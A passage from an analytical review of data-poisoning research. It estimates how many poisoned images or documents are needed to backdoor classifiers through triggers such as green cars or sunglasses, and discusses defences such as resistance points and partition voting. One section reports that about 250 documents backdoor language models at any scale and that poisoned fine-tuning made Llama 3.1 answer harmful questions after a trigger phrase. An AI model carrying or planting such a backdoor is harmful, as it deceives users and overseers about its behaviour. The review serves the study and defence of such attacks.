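Rarity alone should not make a group of images easy to poison. Cars whose owners were born on 29 February are rare, but, as with the random third of the mammograms, nothing in the images distinguishes them from the rest. If an annotator labelled all these cars "frog", the network could only memorize the individual images, and it would still classify new cars with such owners as cars.

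Cars photographed at night are the opposite case, because a network can easily recognize darkness, but a large dataset may contain thousands of correctly labelled night photos of cars that the attacker's poisoned images must outweigh.

Green cars are both rare and easy to distinguish, so they should be easier to poison than groups with only one of these traits. The target label may also matter. In the census data, groups tended to be easier to poison when nearby examples already had the attacker's label. If that carries over to images, it should be easier to get green cars misclassified as "frog" than as "ship", because many frogs are green. It is harder to predict how easily cars with racing stripes could be poisoned, because the stripes are less uniform and cover only a few pixels in a CIFAR-10 image.

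Rarity can make an attribute more distinct. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) finds that backdoors in a broad class of linear models work best when the trigger lies in a direction in which the clean data vary little. If hardly any cars in the clean data are green, greenness is such a direction among the car images.

A network may not need to represent the attribute before the attack. If the attribute is visible in the pixels, training on false labels can teach it to the network, as in Seddik and Seddik's model. Jagielski and colleagues' results for face photographs fit this, since average damage to the worst-hit clusters was greater when the developer retrained the whole network than when only the last layer could change. A developer could test whether a simple classifier can detect green paint from the network's internal representation, but a negative result would be reassuring only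 if the earlier layers stay fixed during retraining.

An annotator can relabel only the images already in the dataset, so the rarest attributes may be impossible for an annotator to use as triggers but easy for an attacker who can add photographs.

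## How many poisoned images centralized training needs

Published attacks on centralized training have used between 12 and about 3,000 poisoned images, which made up 0.007% to 25% of the training set. The table covers attacks on natural groups, attributes and worn objects. It leaves out federated experiments, which measure the attacker's budget in participants, not images, and Shen and colleagues' captioning attack, in which the attacker also changed the loss. Where the group-relative rate has no finite value, the training data contained no correctly labelled images with the trigger.

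| Attack | Study | Poison count | Poison share | Group-relative rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All green cars relabelled "frog" | Sun and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | No finite value | 100% success |
| All 8s on blue relabelled "3" | Sun and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | No finite value | 98% success |
| Foreign category added to a class by the company training the model | Berta and colleagues | 2,500 or 3,000 | 4.8% or 5.7% | No finite value | 90% success |
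| Images scoring highest for "headlight" relabelled "airplane" | Hu and colleagues | 50 | 0.1% | Not reported | 100% success |
| Sunglasses pasted onto faces | Chen and colleagues | 57 | 0.01% | No finite value | About 90% success |
| Real sunglasses on new faces | Chen and colleagues | 40 | 0.007% | No finite value | Every photograph of 2 people out of 5 |
| Real sunglasses on volunteers | Wenger and colleagues (2020) | About 140 | 25% | No finite value | 94–100% success |
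| Wheels, jeans or chairs in existing photographs | Wenger and colleagues (2022) | About 625 | 20% | No finite value | 68% success |
| One cluster in CIFAR-10 | Jagielski and colleagues | 126 | 0.5% | Probably 100% | 74% error |
| One cluster of faces | Jagielski and colleagues | 29 | 0.4% | Probably 100% | 50% target damage |
| Latino or Middle Eastern people over 60 | Jagielski and colleagues | 12 | 0.17% | Between 50% and 200% | 40% target damage |

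Only Jagielski and colleagues clearly left the group's correct labels in place, and they counted every error as a success for the attack. So no study in the table measured how often the network gave the attacker's label when training included a known number of correctly labelled images with the named attribute alongside the poisoned ones.

### The resistance point

In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose a way for developers to measure how much poison their own training procedure can withstand. The developer raises the share of poisoned training data step by step and plots how often the trained network gives the attacker's label to images with the trigger. The curve starts low, rises steeply and then levels off. The *resistance point* is the share at the curve's inflection point, where it stops getting steeper. For simplicity, they use the share at which the attack's success rate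 is halfway between its lowest and highest values. For example, if the network gives the attacker's label to 10% of test images with the trigger when the training data are clean, and to 100% when all the data are poisoned, the resistance point is the share that produces 55%.

A developer doesn't know which trigger an attacker will choose, so the test uses a random pattern that covers 5% of the image:

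1. The developer picks a small share of the training images at random, pastes the pattern onto them and gives them the target label.
2. The developer trains a network on the whole set as usual.
3. The developer pastes the pattern onto every test image and records how many get the target label.
4. The developer repeats this with larger shares. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained 27 networks for each curve.

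They intend the result as a lower limit for all realistic backdoors. A bigger pattern would be easier to learn but, they argue, pointless, because an attacker who can paste on something that large can fool an unpoisoned network. This argument doesn't apply to attributes such as green paint, which can cover much more than 5% of a photograph without anyone editing the image. An attribute trigger could therefore be large and still useful to an attacker, so the test doesn't strictly give a lower limit for attribute triggers.

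For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the resistance point was 0.006%, or three of the 50,000 training images. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then measured four other backdoors on the same dataset. They also searched for training settings, such as the learning rate and the amount of random label noise, that would make the network harder to poison. The table converts their percentages into numbers of images.

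| Trigger | Usual settings | Resistant settings |
|---|---|---|
| Large patch | 3 | 16 |
| Faint pattern on correctly labelled images | 9 | 33 |
| Pattern whose target label depends on the true class | 27 | 72 |
| One pixel | 97 | 294 |
| Pattern that moves and changes size | 128 | 388 |

These are the counts for roughly half of the possible success, so an attacker who wants a reliable backdoor would need more.

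The resistant settings lowered ordinary accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Raising the resistance point for the large patch roughly tenfold lowered it by 15 points, and raising it a hundredfold lowered it by 42. The loss may be greatest for rare images. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cats from CIFAR-10, leaving 500, the resistant settings made the network less accurate on cats. As Feldman's account of rare groups would suggest, a procedure that stops a network from learning a few poisoned images can also stop it from learning rare legitimate ones.

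### Do triggers that work on every class need more images?

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say that composite, physical and semantic triggers need larger poison shares, such as 10%. They base this figure on other researchers' papers, listing 8.3% for a composite trigger, 10% for a pattern that changes position and 33% for a physical trigger. They did not test a natural attribute as a trigger.

These are the shares researchers chose, not the minimum needed. The same list gives 10% for Gu and colleagues' pixel patterns, but in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's own test, a single pixel reached the resistance point at only 0.194%. Their moving pattern, meant to imitate a physical object's changing appearance, needed 0.256%.

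Jagielski and colleagues' attacks, by contrast, did serious damage to small groups at poisoning rates of 0.5% or less. This may be because a trigger meant to work on every class needs more examples than an attack confined to a small group in one class.

The experiment with jeans and other objects seems at first to fit this. With ten classes of 250 clean photographs and a 20% poison share, the attacker has about 62 poisoned photographs per class, which is between the 29 and 126 images that Jagielski and colleagues used against single clusters. If each class needed its own poisoned photographs, a trigger for ten classes would take about ten times as many as a trigger for one.

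But two other results count against the explanation. Three poisoned CIFAR-10 images can come from at most three classes, which together with the target class make up 40% of the test set. The large patch worked on about half of the test images, so it must also have worked on classes from which the attacker had poisoned nothing. Chen and colleagues needed only 57 faces with pasted sunglasses in a dataset of 1,283 people, so at least 95% of those people never appeared in a poisoned image. For a trigger that always looks the same, a network apparently doesn't need examples from every class.

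The trigger's size and consistency explain more of the difference than the number of classes does. The large patch and the moving pattern both had to work on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, but the moving pattern needed about 40 times as many poisoned images. Jeans vary even more than the moving pattern, which could explain why they needed many examples, whether or not the number of classes matters. The percentages for real accessories are high partly because the datasets are small.

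In the jeans experiment, Wenger and colleagues partly tested whether the number of poisoned classes matters. They poisoned only five classes of a ten-class dataset and found the same general pattern as when they poisoned all ten, with the attack succeeding more often as the share of poisoned images rose. They did not look for the smallest number of images that would work in each case. A direct test would train the same network with the same trigger, first with one victim class and then with several, and compare how many poisoned images each case needed to reach the same success rate.

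### A majority vote among green cars

The number of correctly labelled images matters in a simple model in which the network treats all green cars alike. Suppose that it gives each of them a probability *p* of being a frog and 1 − *p* of being a car. If the training set has *s* green cars labelled "car" and *m* labelled "frog", the usual loss on these images is

loss = −*m* ln *p* − *s* ln(1 − *p*)

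The loss is lowest when its derivative, −*m*/*p* + *s*/(1 − *p*), is zero, which gives

*p* = *m* / (*m* + *s*)

The network's best estimate of the probability that a green car is labelled "frog" is therefore the share of green cars with that label, and it predicts "frog" once that share passes one half. Jagielski and colleagues' impossibility theorem relies on this majority rule.

Suppose a dataset of 50,000 images has 30 green cars, all labelled correctly. An attacker who adds 20 green cars labelled "frog" raises *p* to 40%, and the network still predicts "car". With 31 added images, *p* is just above 50% and the prediction changes. An annotator who mislabels existing images needs only 16, because each false label also removes a correct one, leaving 14 green cars labelled "car" and 16 labelled "frog".

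The table extends the example to a web-scale dataset of 100 million images. In the second row, green cars are as common as in the small dataset. In the third, cars make up a smaller share of the images than in the small dataset.

| Invented dataset | Correct green cars | Images to add | Poison share | Images to relabel | Poison share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 images | 30 | 31 | 0.062% | 16 | 0.032% |
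| 100 million, same mixture | 60,000 | 60,001 | 0.060% | 30,001 | 0.030% |
| 100 million, fewer cars | 5,000 | 5,001 | 0.005% | 2,501 | 0.0025% |

If the dataset grows but keeps the same mixture of images, the share that must be poisoned stays almost the same, and the number of poisoned images grows about 2,000-fold. If it grows mostly by gaining unrelated images, the share falls, but the attacker still needs thousands of poisoned images. In both cases, the group-relative rate for an attacker who adds images stays just above 100%.

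The developer of the small dataset could raise the number of poisoned images the attack needs from 31 to 131 by adding 100 correctly labelled images of green cars.

### How real networks depart from the model

Real networks show no sudden change at a poisoning rate of 100%, as Jagielski and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. In their tests on census records, target damage in the worst-hit group defined by attributes was 31% at a poisoning rate of 50%, 47% at 100% and 25% at 200%. Doubling the poison shouldn't weaken an attack, so much of this variation may come from small groups and differences between training runs.

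A network also doesn't treat green cars as separate from other cars, so correctly labelled cars in other colours should raise the number of false labels an attacker needs. The majority model doesn't include this effect.

But green cars differ from one another. If the attacker's images mostly show bright green hatchbacks, they may outnumber the correctly labeled examples of that kind even if they are a minority of all green cars. The network could then misclassify bright green hatchbacks and still recognize a dark green van. An attacker might therefore need fewer than 31 images to target one particular car, but more to target green cars of every shade and body type.

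The resistance point also depends on training settings. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov changed it by a factor of five on CIFAR-10 without altering the data. A majority vote gives the same answer however the developer trains the network, so the figures of 31 and 16 are best read as rough estimates of scale, most useful for comparing datasets with different numbers of correct examples.

### The lethal dose conjecture

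Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, ask how much poison any training method could withstand, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Take one test image, such as a particular green car. Let *n* be the smallest number of clean training images from which the best possible method can usually predict its label. The conjecture says that, with a training set of *N* images,

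largest tolerable number of changes = Θ(*N*/*n*)

The symbol Θ means that the number is proportional to *N*/*n*, with a constant factor that the conjecture doesn't specify. The conjecture assumes an attacker who can add and remove training images and knows the distribution of the clean data. This attacker is stronger than a data supplier, who usually can't remove images.

The reasoning is that a method needs about *n* images to learn the answer. If an attacker has corrupted one image in every *n*, a random sample of that size will contain one corrupted image on average, so there may be no reliable sample to learn from. Wang, Levine and Feizi prove the relationship for three simplified problems:

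- When each of *k* classes has a single, perfectly recognizable kind of image, the method has to learn only which label belongs to which kind. This takes about *k* clean examples, and an attacker can defeat any method by changing about 1/*k* of the data.
- When there are *m* unrelated inputs and the label of one reveals nothing about the others, the method has to memorize each label. The necessary number of clean examples is about *m*, and the attacker's share about 1/*m*.
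- When the images of *k* classes form equally wide bell-shaped clouds, the answer also depends on Δ, a number between 0 and 1 that is small when the test image is almost as close to the centre of a wrong class as to the right one. The method needs about *k*/Δ clean examples, and the attacker's share is about Δ/*k*.

The second problem resembles a dataset of separate subpopulations, and for such a dataset the conjecture agrees with the majority example. If 30 of 50,000 images show green cars, a method with no information about green cars before processing one would need about 1,700 images to reach the first, so *N*/*n* is about 30. With 100 million images and the same proportion of green cars, *N*/*n* is about 60,000.

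But a good method might recognize a green car after seeing only cars of other colours. If such a method needed only 500 images of all kinds, *N*/*n* would be 100, and the 50,000-image dataset could in principle tolerate more poisoned images than its count of 30 green cars suggests. The impossibility theorem excludes such methods by assumption.

The defence Deep Partition Aggregation uses this kind of information. It divides the training set into many parts, trains a separate network on each and lets the networks vote. An added image affects only one part. If 170 out of 250 networks vote "car" and 20 vote "frog", an attacker must change at least 75 votes to tie the two labels, so the defence can guarantee the prediction against 75 added images. The guarantee covers only 37 relabelled images, because changing a label counts as removing one image and adding another.

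In the green-car example, this defence would spread the 30 correctly labelled and 31 poisoned images over 250 parts. At least 189 networks would be trained without any green cars and would have to classify one by its shape. Their votes could make the prediction correct even though most green cars in the training set had false labels. But if the training set held 30 correctly labelled images of an unfamiliar object, the networks trained without them could outvote the others in the same way. Each network would also have only 200 training images.

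If the conjecture is true, this defence is within a constant factor of the best possible one, provided its networks learn from as few images as possible. Wang, Levine and Feizi trained the networks on more varied versions of their images, which helped them learn from less data. At similar accuracy, this roughly doubled the number of changes the defence could withstand on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on German road signs.

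The conjecture concerns one test image at a time, but a backdoor should work on every green car. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates the strength of attacks on a model's general accuracy, because one set of poisoned examples may not be able to affect many different test images at once. Backdoors triggered by a varied attribute could have the same problem on a smaller scale. The number of poisoned images needed to change the prediction for one green hatchback might not be enough to change it for green vans and sports cars as well.

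### A near-constant count in language models

For a fixed task and mixture of data, the conjecture implies that the number of poisoned examples training can tolerate grows in proportion to the dataset. By contrast, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues, reports that the number needed to attack ordinary language-model training stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models more text, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each contained some ordinary text, an artificial trigger phrase and random gibberish.

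A successful backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the phrase. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a more than 20-fold difference.

This may be partly because larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean text. But the result also held when the researchers kept the model the same size and trained it on half or twice the usual amount of text. When they continued training an existing model with poison shares from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

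They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that adapts a finished model to a task. Their poisoned examples taught Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, to answer harmful questions when these contained a trigger phrase. From the results, Souly and colleagues derived this formula for *b* poisoned examples in a dataset of *N*:

success rate = 0.86 × *N*^(−0.86^*b*)

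For a fixed success rate, *b* grows roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of *N*. According to the formula, raising *N* from 1,000 to 100,000 examples would require only three or four more poisoned ones. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same range of data, so this one isn't a safe basis for predictions about much larger datasets.

With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value. An attacker who doesn't know the training settings therefore can't rely on one fixed number of poisoned examples, even if the size of the dataset hardly matters.

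The result from Souly and colleagues doesn't contradict the lethal dose conjecture. The conjecture describes what the best possible defence could withstand, while they tested ordinary training, which may fail with far less poison. Their trigger, unlike a natural attribute, is an artificial phrase that presumably never appears in the clean text, so adding more clean text doesn't add correct examples of how to respond to it. The group-relative rate therefore has no finite value, whether the model trains on 6 billion or 260 billion words or parts of words.

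Green cars are different because a larger image dataset usually contains more of them, most with correct labels. In the majority model, a fixed number of poisoned images would be enough as the dataset grows only if the developer's new images included no green cars. For example, 250 poisoned images would easily outnumber 30 correctly labeled green cars, but not 5,000.

In one experiment, Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger phrase, using 90 or 180 poisoned examples among 10,000. The thousands of ordinary examples did not prevent the backdoor, but further training on about 100 examples that contradicted it, German questions with English answers, lowered its success rate to below 30%. These examples came after the poisoned ones and did not contain the trigger, so they are not quite the same as correctly labelled green cars mixed into a dataset.

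### Evidence from larger image datasets

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's tests of the large patch extend to ImageNet, and allow a rough comparison of counts in image datasets of different sizes.

| Dataset | Training images | Resistance point | Poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.006% | 3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 60,000 | 0.035% | 21 |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 0.031% | About 50 |
| ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 0.004% | About 51 |

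Both the number of poisoned images needed and their share of the training data varied across datasets. CelebA and ImageNet needed almost the same number, although ImageNet is eight times as large. ImageNet needed 17 times as many as CIFAR-10, but a similar share. Fashion-MNIST needed seven times as many as CIFAR-10, although it is only slightly larger. The tasks and training settings also differed between datasets, and those differences may matter more than dataset size.

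For named attributes, Gupta and colleagues' relabelling attacks on CelebA come closer to the evidence needed. They varied the share of a group's images that were relabelled, in a dataset about an eighth the size of ImageNet. But the attacks had no single target label.

The jeans experiment used a single target label and varied the share of poisoned images. For both ImageNet and Open Images, Wenger and colleagues found that a larger share made the backdoor more successful and, less predictably, also improved accuracy on ordinary photographs. The ImageNet version used only about ten classes, so it was far from ImageNet-scale training.

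The researchers also added clean photographs from other classes to this selection. The table shows how often the jeans backdoor worked. The shares in the last two rows are based on the assumption that the number of poisoned photographs stayed at about 450.

| Clean classes added | Poison share | Success, Open Images | Success, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 20% | 75% | 71% |
| 5 | About 13% | 68% | 64% |
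| 10 | About 10% | 63% | 58% |

Halving the share therefore lowered success by only 12 or 13 percentage points. Some of that drop may have come from giving the network twice as many classes to distinguish without adjusting its training. The added photographs could also have included correctly labeled pictures of people in jeans, since Wenger and colleagues describe removing pictures of objects from the poisoned classes but do not mention removing pictures of jeans.

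The networks had already been trained on all of ImageNet before the attack. For the ImageNet version, that training presumably included many of the relabelled photographs with their correct labels. The backdoor still worked more than half the time, so correct examples from an earlier stage of training may offer limited protection if the final stage contains only false ones. If a developer downloads a network trained on millions of images and adapts it with a few thousand new ones, the attack's success could depend on how many correctly labelled green cars are in the new dataset. In that case, 31 false labels might be enough even if the original collection had thousands of correctly labelled green cars.
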